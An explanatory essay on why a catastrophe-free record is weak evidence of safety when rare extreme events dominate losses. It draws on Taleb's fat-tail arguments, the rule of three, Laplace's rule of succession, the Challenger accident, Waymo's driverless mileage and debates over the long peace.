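# What a Record Without Catastrophe Says About Safety When Rare Events Dominate Losses

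## What does it mean to call a clean safety record weak evidence?

A clean safety record is a period of use in which nobody has observed a catastrophe, even if smaller harms occurred. A catastrophe here is an event that would outweigh all the smaller harms before it combined. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former derivatives trader who later taught risk engineering at New York University, argues that a clean record is weak evidence of safety wherever a few extreme events account for most of the harm.

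Taleb's best-known illustration, which appears in *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), is a turkey that people feed every day for 1,000 days and kill on day 1,001. Each feeding strengthens the statistical case that humans care about its welfare, so the turkey has the most data and the most confidence on the evening before it dies.

Taleb adapted the story from the British philosopher Bertrand Russell. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell (1912) noted that domestic animals expect food when they see the person who usually feeds them, but that the person who feeds a chicken one day "wrings its neck instead". Russell was asking whether past cases ever give a reason to expect the next one, which philosophers call the problem of induction. He answered, in the chapter *On Induction*, that repetition makes the next case more probable, and that enough repetition makes it almost certain, but never completely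 so. Someone who has seen a great many white swans may reasonably conclude that all swans are probably white, but knowing that colour varies a good deal within animal species is a reason to trust that conclusion less.

In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Taleb asks how much an exception matters once it comes, which he separates from the philosophers' question of whether an exception is possible. A black swan disproves one of an ornithologist's generalisations, but some exceptions do far more damage. A friend of Taleb's bought a package of subprime loans with borrowed money after a seller told him that "30 years of history show that the trade is safe". The banks' profits in the good years were real, but by Taleb's account they lost more in the crisis of 2007–2008 than they had earned in the whole history of banking.

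### Thin tails and fat tails

Whether one exception can outweigh everything before it depends on the kind of quantity involved. Taleb's test is to take a sample of 1,000 people and add the most extreme person on the planet. Suppose the 1,000 average 1.7 metres in height, and someone 2.5 metres tall joins them. The average rises by less than a millimetre, and the newcomer accounts for about 0.15% of the combined height. Now suppose each of the 1,000 owns $100,000, and someone with $100 billion joins them. Their combined wealth goes from $100 million to $100.1 billion, and the newcomer owns 99.9% of it. (Taleb, using Bill Gates, puts the jump at more than a hundred-thousandfold. That would take a much poorer thousand, but nothing hangs on the difference.)

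The "tail" of a distribution is its far end, where the extreme values lie. Height is thin-tailed because no single observation ever dominates the total, while wealth is fat-tailed because one or a few extreme observations can make up nearly all of the total. Taleb calls the thin-tailed domain Mediocristan, where he places body weight and car accidents, and the fat-tailed domain Extremistan, where he places earthquake damage, book sales and deaths in war.

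The two domains also differ in how a very bad total arises. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) imagines picking two people at random and finding that their heights add up to 4.1 metres. The most likely combination is 2.05 metres each. If two people instead have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000. Harm in Mediocristan likewise reaches a terrible total through many moderately bad events, which anyone keeping watch would see accumulate. In Extremistan, the total probably comes from a single event, and the years before it can look ordinary.

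Statisticians usually describe fat tails with a power law. In symbols, the probability that an event exceeds some large size *x* is roughly proportional to *x*<sup>−α</sup>. In words, every time the size doubles, events at least that large become rarer by the same factor. Taleb gives an invented example about wealth:

| Richer than | Share of people |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 62.5 |
| $2 million | 1 in 250 |
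| $4 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| $8 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| $16 million | 1 in 16,000 |

Each doubling of wealth makes such people four times rarer, so 1 person in 64,000 has more than $32 million. On a bell curve, which describes height well, the odds fall much faster. The chance of landing more than three standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average is about 1 in 740, and the chance of landing more than six above it is about 1 in a billion. Doubling the distance from three to six therefore makes the outcome more than a million times rarer.

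The tail exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. In the wealth example α is 2. The lower α is, the more extreme events dominate the total. Suppose deaths per accident follow a power law with α = 2. Accidents that kill between 20 and 40 people are then a quarter as common as those that kill between 10 and 20, and each kills about twice as many people, so the larger accidents cause half as many deaths in total. At α = 1, the larger accidents are half as common and twice as deadly, so they cause as many deaths as the smaller ones. The same holds for each further doubling in size, without limit, so the long-run average number of deaths per accident is infinite.

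Small differences in α have large effects. In Taleb's publishing example, lowering α from 2.3 to 2 triples the sales of books that sell over a million copies. But nobody observes α directly, and across more than 40,000 estimates from economic data, Taleb found a mean error above 1, which is enough to confuse an α of 2 with an α of 3.

### The round-trip fallacy

Taleb calls the turkey's mistake the "round-trip fallacy", which the *Glossary* of *The Black Swan* defines as confusing absence of evidence of Black Swans with evidence of their absence. Applied to safety, the fallacy is to treat "there is no evidence of disaster" as if it meant "there is evidence of no disaster". This turns a fact about what people have observed into a conclusion about the process that produced those observations.

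Failing to find something is sometimes good evidence that it isn't there. Someone looking for their keys has good evidence that they are elsewhere after searching the whole house, but very little after opening one drawer. With rare events, a clean record is usually more like a search of one drawer, because the danger would probably not have appeared yet. Taleb points out that most histories of processes prone to Black Swans contain no Black Swan, so a safe process and a dangerous one will often leave the same record. The fallacy is better treated as a matter of degree, although the glossary's wording makes it sound all-or-nothing. A clean record is stronger evidence of safety when the danger was more likely to have appeared by now. Russell's principle allows for this, which is why a clean record is called weak evidence instead of no evidence.

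Fat tails widen the gap, because one enormous deviation is enough to rule out thin tails, while no quiet stretch can rule out fat ones on its own. Taleb's example is the Argentine stock market, which fell so far on 12 August 2019 that anyone who had estimated its tail from earlier prices had to revise the estimate that day.

So a clean record cannot settle which domain it comes from. The *Glossary* describes this problem as circular, because people need data to find out the distribution and need the distribution to know whether they have enough data. Escaping the circle requires knowledge from outside the record. Nobody has to measure a large sample to exclude a person 200 miles tall because, as Taleb (2004) observed in *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, everybody has a mother of some size, and physical limits rule out such a height. The 2020 book likewise says that quiet data cannot rule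 out fat tails "unless we understand the process very well". The butcher has that understanding, so the turkey's last day does not surprise him. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how close anyone is to having the same kind of understanding.

### How the argument developed

Taleb took about two decades to put the argument into its present form. *Fooled by Randomness* (2001) already separates how often something happens from how much it matters. A trader in the book thinks a market is more likely to rise than fall by the end of the month, but he bets on a fall because he expects any fall to be much larger than the likely rise.

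In April 2004 Taleb wrote a newspaper article about the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, using "black swan" for an event outside normal expectations. In an accompanying talk, he contrasted physical quantities such as height with prices, which show what he then called "type-2 randomness". Prices have no physical limit, and in the German hyperinflation a currency could go from one to a billion.

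*The Black Swan* (2007) popularized the names Mediocristan and Extremistan. Its prologue describes a Black Swan as an event that lies outside regular expectations, has an extreme impact, and prompts people to invent explanations afterwards that make it look predictable. In 2008, during the banking crisis, *The Fourth Quadrant* crossed the two domains with two kinds of decision: those that depend only on whether something happens and those that also depend on how large it is. Taleb trusts statistical methods least where size matters and the tails are fat.

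*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* provides the mathematics and lists 17 consequences, one of which is that the difference between absence of evidence and evidence of absence grows as tails get fatter. Taleb is also somewhat less pessimistic about data here than in his earlier writing. The prologue to *The Black Swan* says that nothing in the past can convincingly point to a Black Swan event. By 2020, Taleb thinks that analysts can sometimes estimate the tail exponent α reasonably well and use it to extrapolate to events larger than any in their data. This is a little hard to reconcile with the large errors he reported in 2008, and it helps only where people have some sizeable events to extrapolate from.

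### Three claims inside one story

The turkey story bundles together three claims, and each can be true without the others.

A clean record gives little information about how often catastrophes happen if they are rare compared with the length of the record. Taleb estimates that it takes about 3,000 days of data to establish the rate of an event that happens once in 1,000 days, and 15,000 days or more for one that happens once in 5,000 days. This limit follows from counting alone and doesn't depend on fat tails. A formula called the rule of three quantifies it.

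Even if we knew how often catastrophes happen, we wouldn't know how much harm to expect, and Taleb claims that a clean record is even weaker evidence about harm. An ordinary plane crash kills perhaps 100 to 400 people, and safety managers sensibly try to reduce the number of crashes. Taleb then imagines a crash that kills everyone who has ever flown. A tally of crashes would count each as one event. Counting wars has the same problem, because wars have no typical size. Taleb expects a war that kills more than 5 million people to kill around 10 million or more, and one that kills more than 500 million to kill a billion or more. When tails are fat, part of the true average comes from events larger than any yet seen.

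Both of these claims assume that the future will resemble the past, an assumption Taleb calls generous. The remaining claim is that it may not, so even a long record may not apply to what comes next. This was the turkey's problem. The people who fed it were also going to kill it, so its death was not a one-in-a-thousand accident that might have struck on any morning, and a second thousand days of feeding would have taught it nothing useful. Conditions can also change because people feel safe. Taleb argues that if officials had considered the attacks of September 2001 a conceivable risk the day before, airliners would have had locks on their cockpit doors and the attacks would probably not have happened.

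The turkey is therefore a slightly misleading example for an argument about fat tails. It shows that a long record can fail to apply, which can also happen when tails are thin. Taleb more or less concedes this when he writes that Black Swans are not about fat tails, and that fat tails only make them worse.

Applying the argument to AI assumes that the worst harms AI could cause are far larger than any it has caused so far. If AI harms have a ceiling not far above what people have already seen, the claim about size loses most of its force. The claims about frequency and changing conditions would still hold, but less would be at stake. When Taleb does not know which domain he is in, he assumes Extremistan "for the sake of decision making". That is a rule for acting cautiously under ignorance, and it gives no independent reason to believe the assumption about AI.

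## How much does a run without disasters say about how often they happen?

A clean record limits how often catastrophes can plausibly be happening, and the limit depends on how many chances they have had. Suppose every trial (a flight, an operation, a year) has the same probability *p* of ending in disaster, and no trial affects any other. One trial then goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* trials in a row go well with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The larger *p* is, the luckier a clean run would have to be. To find the highest *p* worth taking seriously, statisticians usually ask which value would give a clean run only a 5% chance:

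(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms turns this into *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. After *n* clean trials, the probability of disaster per trial is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Taleb's estimate that it takes about 3,000 days of data to establish the rate of a once-in-1,000-days event matches the rule, since 3/3,000 is 1/1,000.

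Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, applies it to proofreading. Someone who finds no typos in 20 pages can say that fewer than 15% of pages have one, and after 200 clean pages the figure drops to 1.5%. (Solving the equation exactly gives 13.9% for the 20 pages, so the shortcut is a little rough for short runs.) Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), writing for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30 patients. They wanted surgeons to stop treating a technique as safe because nobody had yet come to harm from it, and they took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand with the title *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

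The 95% means that any *p* above 3/*n* would have given the clean run less than a 1 in 20 chance. It doesn't mean that *p* has a 95% chance of being below 3/*n*. A surgeon with 300 clean operations can therefore rule out complication rates above 1% at that confidence level. But a rate of 1% is still compatible with the record, and it would lead to an average of three complications in the next 300 operations. In general, a record of *n* clean trials is compatible with an average of up to about three disasters in the next *n*.

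### Laplace's rule of succession

The rule of three gives a ceiling. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wanted the probability that the next trial goes wrong, and for that he needed a starting opinion about *p*. He treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. Each value then gains or loses weight according to how probable it made the record, so after *n* clean trials the weight on *p* is proportional to (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The average of *p* under those weights is

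1/(*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession gives Taleb's turkey, after 1,000 feedings, a 1 in 1,002 chance of dying the next day. Under the same assumptions, the chance that a record of *n* clean trials will be followed by another *n* clean trials is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or just over one half. Laplace's method also gives nearly the same 95% ceiling as before on the chance of an event per trial, about 3/(*n* + 1).

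Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He took recorded history as 5,000 years and put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons should be far more confident.

That remark points to the rule's weakness, its starting opinion. Treating all values of *p* as equally likely means giving a disaster rate between 50% and 51% the same weight as one between 0% and 1%, and hardly anyone believes that about an aircraft. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of expressing ignorance, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and roughly halves Laplace's answer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral starting points can give conflicting answers. It argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that analysts should therefore build in what they know.

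Caution can also mislead when people combine ceilings, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises about the rule of three. Suppose a machine has ten parts and has run 300 times without any of them failing. The rule gives each part a ceiling of 1%, and adding those up gives 10% for the machine. But the machine has also run 300 times without failing, so its ceiling is 1%. A ceiling is a poor substitute for a best estimate because it is the worst rate that the record leaves plausible.

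### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

A record without catastrophes is some evidence that a system is safe, so the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which people often use to answer appeals to a clean record, is false if taken literally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, explains why in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. A person's present confidence that a system is dangerous is a weighted average of the confidence they would have after seeing a catastrophe and the confidence they would have after seeing none. If seeing one would raise their confidence, seeing none must lower it for the average to equal their present confidence.

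Yudkowsky's example is a hearing in February 1942, at which the California politician Earl Warren discussed the danger of sabotage by Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that there had been none, Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that the saboteurs were waiting for their moment. A hidden network might have waited, but a period without sabotage was even more likely if no network existed, so the lack of sabotage was evidence against one, if only slight.

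How much it counts depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the odds someone held beforehand by this ratio gives the odds they should hold afterwards. Take a technology with four clean years behind it, and compare various levels of annual risk with a very low one, 0.01%. The last column shows what happens to someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely:

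| Annual risk of catastrophe | Chance of four clean years | Likelihood ratio against 0.01% | Probability of the higher risk, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.1% | 0.961 | 49.0% |
| 10% | 65.6% | 0.656 | 39.6% |
| 25% | 31.6% | 0.317 | 24.0% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 0.063 | 5.9% |

Four clean years nearly rule out a 50% annual risk, but they make a 1% risk only about 4% less favoured than it was, even though 1% is a hundred times the rival figure. It would take about 300 clean years to reduce the odds on the 1% risk to 1 in 20. So a clean record is evidence of safety, contrary to the slogan, but it is often weak evidence.

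The philosopher Elliott Sober used fossils to reach a similar position in a 2009 paper on the slogan. Finding a fossil that is intermediate between two species is good evidence that they share an ancestor, but failing to find one is only very weak evidence against it, because fossils rarely form and people rarely find them. Evidence about catastrophes is lopsided in the same way. If the risk is either 1% or 0.01% a year, a single catastrophe multiplies the odds on the higher risk by 100, while a clean year multiplies them by about 0.99. It would take more than 460 clean years to offset one catastrophe.

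In another post, Cook defends the value of clean records. If 40% of 10,000 tumours carry a mutation, the uncertainty about the true share is around one percentage point. If none carries it, the uncertainty is around a hundredth of a point, because it shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the sample size. Zero is therefore an unusually informative result. One of Cook's readers replied with the example of a box of a million marbles. After 1,000 draws without a black marble, the box might contain none or exactly one, and there is no way to tell which from the draws, since a single black marble would have stayed hidden 99.9% of the time. Both are right. The draws do show that fewer than about 3,000 of the million marbles are black, but whether that is rare enough depends on how much harm drawing one would do.

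Other readers objected that an absence of recorded harm is evidence of safety only if someone has looked for harm. The likelihood ratio already accounts for this, because a danger that nobody would notice doesn't make an empty record any less likely. The objection matters less for catastrophes, which are hard to overlook, than for smaller harms and warning signs.

### The Space Shuttle

By late January 1986 the Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. On the next flight, Challenger broke apart after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Before that flight, the rule of three would have put the ceiling on the loss rate at 12.5%. The exact calculation gives 11.7%, so the record was compatible with losing more than one flight in nine.

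Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

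The 24 successful flights could hardly help anyone choose between these two estimates. A run of 24 successes had a 79% chance if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were right. Someone who had thought the estimates equally likely before the flights should have given the managers' only a 56% probability afterwards. Challenger then shifted the odds a thousandfold towards the engineers' estimate. To support the managers' figure from flight records alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

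The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011. The second loss, Columbia in 2003, came after another 87 successful flights. Two losses in 135 flights is about 1 in 68, but with so few events the 95% range is wide, roughly 0.2% to 5%. The engineers' estimate is well within that range. Under the managers' estimate, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was about one in a million. Even at a loss rate of 1 in 68, there was a 70% chance that the first 24 flights would all succeed.

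Better evidence was available before Challenger flew. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had looked at all previous rocket flights and counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but he doubted that the technology of the time could reach 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle had two solid rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that the rockets Ullian counted carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noticed that the officials appealed to history to justify their refusal to estimate reliability from it.

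A record that includes failures can tell us much more, as the main engines show. They had failed seriously perhaps 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 times in the first half and three times in the second. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the risk at 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding any risk from faults that engineers knew about but had not yet fixed. Management's figure for the engines was again 1 in 100,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300. The rule of three assumes that *p* is constant, but for the engines it fell between the two halves as engineers found and fixed faults.

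During the 24 successful flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the solid rockets, and had sometimes blown past them. Managers took the flights' safe return as evidence that erosion was acceptable. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The rings were not designed to erode, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. He compared relying on earlier successes to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next". If a loaded gun has one round in six chambers, surviving that shot lowers the odds that the gun is loaded rather than empty by only a sixth. Before Challenger's last flight, anyone who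 counted only lost Shuttles would have seen 24 successes and missed the evidence that the seals were failing.

### Driverless cars

Cars offer far more trials than spacecraft. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same equation as the rule of three to calculate that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take two months to cover the distance needed for injuries and 12.5 years to cover the distance needed for deaths.

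Demonstrating safety takes the fewest miles when the record is perfect. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. If the cars' death rate were 20% below the human one, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release. They also noted that the safer the cars become, the harder it is to measure how safe they are. Testers of highly reliable software face the same problem.

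Ten years later one company has driven almost exactly the mileage in their first calculation. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel through June 2026. The calendar estimates aged badly, because the fleet grew. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, the safety engineer Philip Koopman reckoned, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. The required number of miles has not changed, though, and what Waymo's mileage can settle depends on the harm:

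| Harm | Expected over 271.3 million miles at human rates | Waymo's record |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes causing any injury | about 1,023 | about 182 |
| Crashes causing serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Deaths | about 3 | at least 1 |

The first two rows use Waymo's comparison with human drivers on similar streets in the same cities, and the third uses the national rate from 2013. Waymo has had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. Chance cannot explain gaps that large, but Waymo's method might explain part of them, because many human crashes go unreported and Waymo adjusted the injury benchmark to account for this. However, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers over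 about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The study excluded minor scrapes that an ordinary driver would never report.

At the national rate, human driving would have led to only about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would just about reach 95% confidence that Waymo's death rate is lower. But there has been at least one death. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a review of 78 serious Waymo crashes, mentions a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, was thrown into the path of another car and died. Although the Waymo may well have been blameless, the human death rate also includes deaths that were somebody else's fault. One death raises the distance needed for 95% confidence from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and each further death raises it again. Waymo says it has not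 driven enough for a meaningful comparison of fatalities.

Waymo may soon have driven enough miles to show that its death rate is lower than the human one. If that rate is as far below the human one as its injury rate is, Waymo would have a better than 80% chance of proving itself safer than the national average by about 580 million miles. At the pace of early 2026, roughly 17 million miles a month, it would reach that distance around the end of 2027. Kalra and Paddock's estimate of billions of miles applies to small improvements, and an 80% improvement takes far fewer miles to detect.

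In the meantime, the results for serious injuries give some reason to expect fewer deaths, because the crashes that kill people are often more violent versions of those that injure them. That inference depends on knowing how crashes work, and the count of deaths alone could not support it. Taleb places car accidents among the thin-tailed risks, where it is reasonable to infer severe harms from moderate ones. The same inference is much less safe where one event can outweigh all the others.

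The public argument over robotaxis has partly been about which harms to count. In January 2026 the journalist David Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that driverless cars make mistakes no human would, such as driving into floodwater or through an active crime scene. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that what matters is whether such mistakes outnumber the human mistakes the cars avoid, and that Waymo puts people in harm's way 80% to 90% less often on many measures. The Argument has the better case on injuries in the places where Waymo operates. Zipper's headline still holds for deaths and for roads that Waymo has hardly used. The published comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities in it gets much snow.

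For other companies the evidence is thinner, because a crash count is of little use without the number of miles driven. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company in its data disclosed its driverless miles. In China, the robotaxi service Apollo Go says it has driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the government publishes no crash data, and a researcher told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about crashes. Since people would probably not hear about crashes there, the small number of reports is weak evidence that few have happened.

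Counting miles can mislead when one failure affects many cars at once. In April 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped all over Wuhan at about the same time, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Each mile is a fresh trial for a danger that affects one car at a time, such as a misjudged left turn. For a fault in software that every car shares, the number of trials may be closer to the number of software releases than to the number of miles, because the fault can affect the whole fleet at once. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many releases, and the newest release has driven only a small part of them.

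## Why does a clean record say even less about how much harm to expect?

A clean record puts only a loose limit on the harm to expect from catastrophes, because the limit grows with the size of the catastrophe. Suppose one catastrophe would cost *C*, in lives or in money, and *n* periods have passed without one. By the rule of three, the chance per period could still be about 3/*n*, so the expected loss per period could be as high as about

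3*C*/*n*

If the worst possible accident at a site would kill 10 people, 1,000 clean days are compatible with an average of up to 0.03 deaths a day, or about 11 a year. If the worst accident would kill 10 million people, the same record is compatible with an average of up to 30,000 deaths a day. Lowering that upper limit to 0.03 would take a billion clean days, or about 2.7 million years.

The true figure may be far below the ceiling, but the record cannot show that, because a run of clean days looks the same whether *C* is 10 or 10 million.

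With fat tails there is no single *C*, because catastrophes come in many sizes. The important quantity is then the share of average harm that comes from events larger than any on record.

### The hidden part of the mean

In *What You See and What You Don't See*, Taleb (2020) splits the true mean at *K*, the largest of *n* observations. One part comes from events up to *K*, and the other, which he calls hidden, comes from larger events that nobody has observed yet. The size of the hidden part depends on how often events exceed *K* and how large they are when they do.

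The chance that the next event exceeds *K*, the largest of the *n* past events, does not depend on whether the tails are thin, as for heights, or heavy, as for the sizes of wars. If the past events and the next one all come from the same process, each of the *n* + 1 is equally likely to be the largest, so the next event exceeds *K* with probability 1/(*n* + 1), or about 1/*n*. This probability is an average over all the records that the process might have produced. The true chance of exceeding *K* may be higher or lower for a particular record, but it is below 3/*n* in about 95% of records, which is the rule of three again.

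The tails do affect how large the record-breaking events are. Take a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, in which every event is at least as large as some minimum *L* and the probability of exceeding a size *x* is (*L*/*x*)<sup>α</sup>. If α is above 1, its mean is

α*L*/(α − 1)

To find what events above *K* contribute, multiply each size *x* by its probability density, α*L*<sup>α</sup>/*x*<sup>α+1</sup>, and integrate from *K* upwards. The result is

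α*L*<sup>α</sup>*K*<sup>1−α</sup>/(α − 1)

Dividing this by the mean leaves (*L*/*K*)<sup>α−1</sup> as the hidden share. Now write *q* for the probability of exceeding *K*, which is (*L*/*K*)<sup>α</sup>. The hidden share is then *q*<sup>1−1/α</sup>. Since *q* is typically around 1/*n*, the share is typically around *n*<sup>1/α−1</sup>. For the exact average, Taleb's result that *q* follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/*n* adds one correction:

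average hidden share = *n*<sup>1/α−1</sup> × Γ(2 − 1/α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Here it always lies between 0.88 and 1, so it changes little. With 1,000 observations, the formula gives:

| Tail exponent α | Chance that the next event is the largest yet | Share of the mean from events larger than any seen | Observations needed to cut that share to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
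| 3 | 0.1% | 0.9% | about 27 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 2.8% | about 80 |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 9% | about 700 |
| 1.1 | 0.1% | 51% | about 60 billion |

For adult heights, the hidden share would be only slightly above 0.1%, because a person taller than the tallest of 1,000 is not much taller. At α = 1.1, even after 1,000 harmful events had been carefully recorded, half of the average harm would typically come from events larger than any recorded, including any catastrophe. At α = 1 or below, the mean is infinite, and no amount of data reduces the hidden share.

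The calculation assumes that the power law continues far beyond *K*. If something prevents events much larger than those already seen, the hidden share may be tiny, but we cannot tell from observations up to *K* whether such a limit exists.

### Why observed averages usually fall short

Suppose an accident causes a loss of 1,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on each trial. The true mean loss is 1 per trial. After 100 trials, there is a 90% chance that no accident has happened, so that the observed average is 0. In the remaining cases the average is at least 10. The many small underestimates and the few large overestimates cancel out across all possible samples, so the sample mean is unbiased, and Taleb overstates the point when he writes that it will "necessarily" underestimate the true mean. But people usually have only one sample, and its mean will probably be too low. In large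 samples from a power law with α between 1 and 2, the chance of an underestimate is close to 1/α, which is 67% at α = 1.5 and 91% at α = 1.1.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights follow a power law but still average 1.7 metres. One American would be as tall as the Empire State Building, about 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Anyone walking past these people in a line would see mostly tiny people and estimate an average far below 1.7 metres, until a giant raised the estimate.

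More data corrects the average only slowly. With thin tails, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as much data. With α between 1 and 2, the error shrinks in proportion to *n*<sup>1/α−1</sup>, the same rate as the hidden share. Halving it takes eight times as much data at α = 1.5 and about 2,000 times as much at α = 1.1. In the familiar "80/20" pattern, a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land and α is about 1.16. Cirillo and Taleb estimate in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts* that a reliable average then takes 10<sup>13</sup> times as much data as it would with a bell curve.

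Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo, a specialist in extreme risks, therefore recommend a "back-door" route, estimating α first and calculating the mean from it. This works better because every event in the tail affects the estimate of α, whereas one or two very large events can determine the sample mean. The method still needs many events. Suppose the true α is 1.2 and the record contains 100 events from the tail. The standard error of the estimate is α/√*n*, or 0.12, so estimates will mostly fall between 0.96 and 1.44. The true mean is 6 times the minimum size *L*, but an estimate of 1.44 would put it at 3.3 times *L*, and an estimate of 1 or less would make it infinite.

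Those 100 events must also come from the tail of the distribution, where the power law holds. Clauset found that wars between states follow a power law only above about 7,000 battle deaths, and smaller wars follow a slightly different curve. Only 51 of the 95 wars in his data were large enough to use. A record with no large events may therefore contain no evidence about α.

### The long peace

No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, and scholars disagree about whether this is due to a real change or to luck. In his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker described long declines in many kinds of violence, including murder, torture and war. The disputed part is the "long peace", the historian John Lewis Gaddis's name for the near absence of wars between great powers or developed states since 1945.

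Taleb attacked the book in an essay with the title *The Long Peace is a Statistical Illusion*. Pinker, in *Fooled by Belligerence*, replied that he had described the past and had repeatedly denied that it ruled out a huge war. Nor had he relied only on counting wars. He pointed out that territorial conquest had all but vanished, that conscription and military spending as a share of GDP had fallen sharply, and that developed states no longer seriously considered war with one another. Scholars had noticed many of these changes more than three decades earlier, so nobody could say that people had picked them out after a lucky run. (Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has since weakened the point about conquest.)

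*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) examines a much longer record of 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in the year 60 to the war against Islamic State. The list also includes mass killings by a few dictatorships. The median conflict killed 40,000 people and three quarters killed fewer than 182,000, but the average was about 1.07 million because a few conflicts were far larger.

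Very large wars have been far enough apart that 70 years without one is unremarkable. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people were 93 years apart on average, and those that killed at least 10 million were 133 years apart. If wars that kill at least 10 million arrive at random at that rate, 70 years will pass without one 59% of the time. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the timing of large conflicts over the past 500 years. They also recall the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who in 1858 credited moral progress for Europe's recent peace of almost forty years, but the following century was the most murderous in history.

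*No peace in our time?*, a forum post, pointed out that the waits between wars are shorter if each war's deaths are scaled up to the present world population. After scaling, conflicts equivalent to 10 million deaths came every 52 years on average, and the chance of going 70 years without one would be 26%. That makes the long peace more surprising, but still not very surprising.

In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, a follow-up note, Taleb asked whether the apparent fall in the size of wars since 1945 could be an illusion created by starting the count at a peak. He simulated 100,000 histories that began with a war as large as the Second World War and continued with no change in the underlying risk. The real downward slope was less than a third of a standard deviation from the average simulated one, so a decline that steep is ordinary after a giant war, even if the danger stays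 the same.

Pinker and his critics also disagreed about what "safer" means. Pinker argued that the chance of war could have fallen while the damage from the worst possible war had risen, so it was meaningless to ask whether the world was safer overall. Cirillo and Taleb argued that extreme events make up most of the average, so it is incoherent to say that violence has fallen but the risk of extreme events may not have. They compared this to calling nuclear weapons "very safe as they only kill a small percentage of the time".

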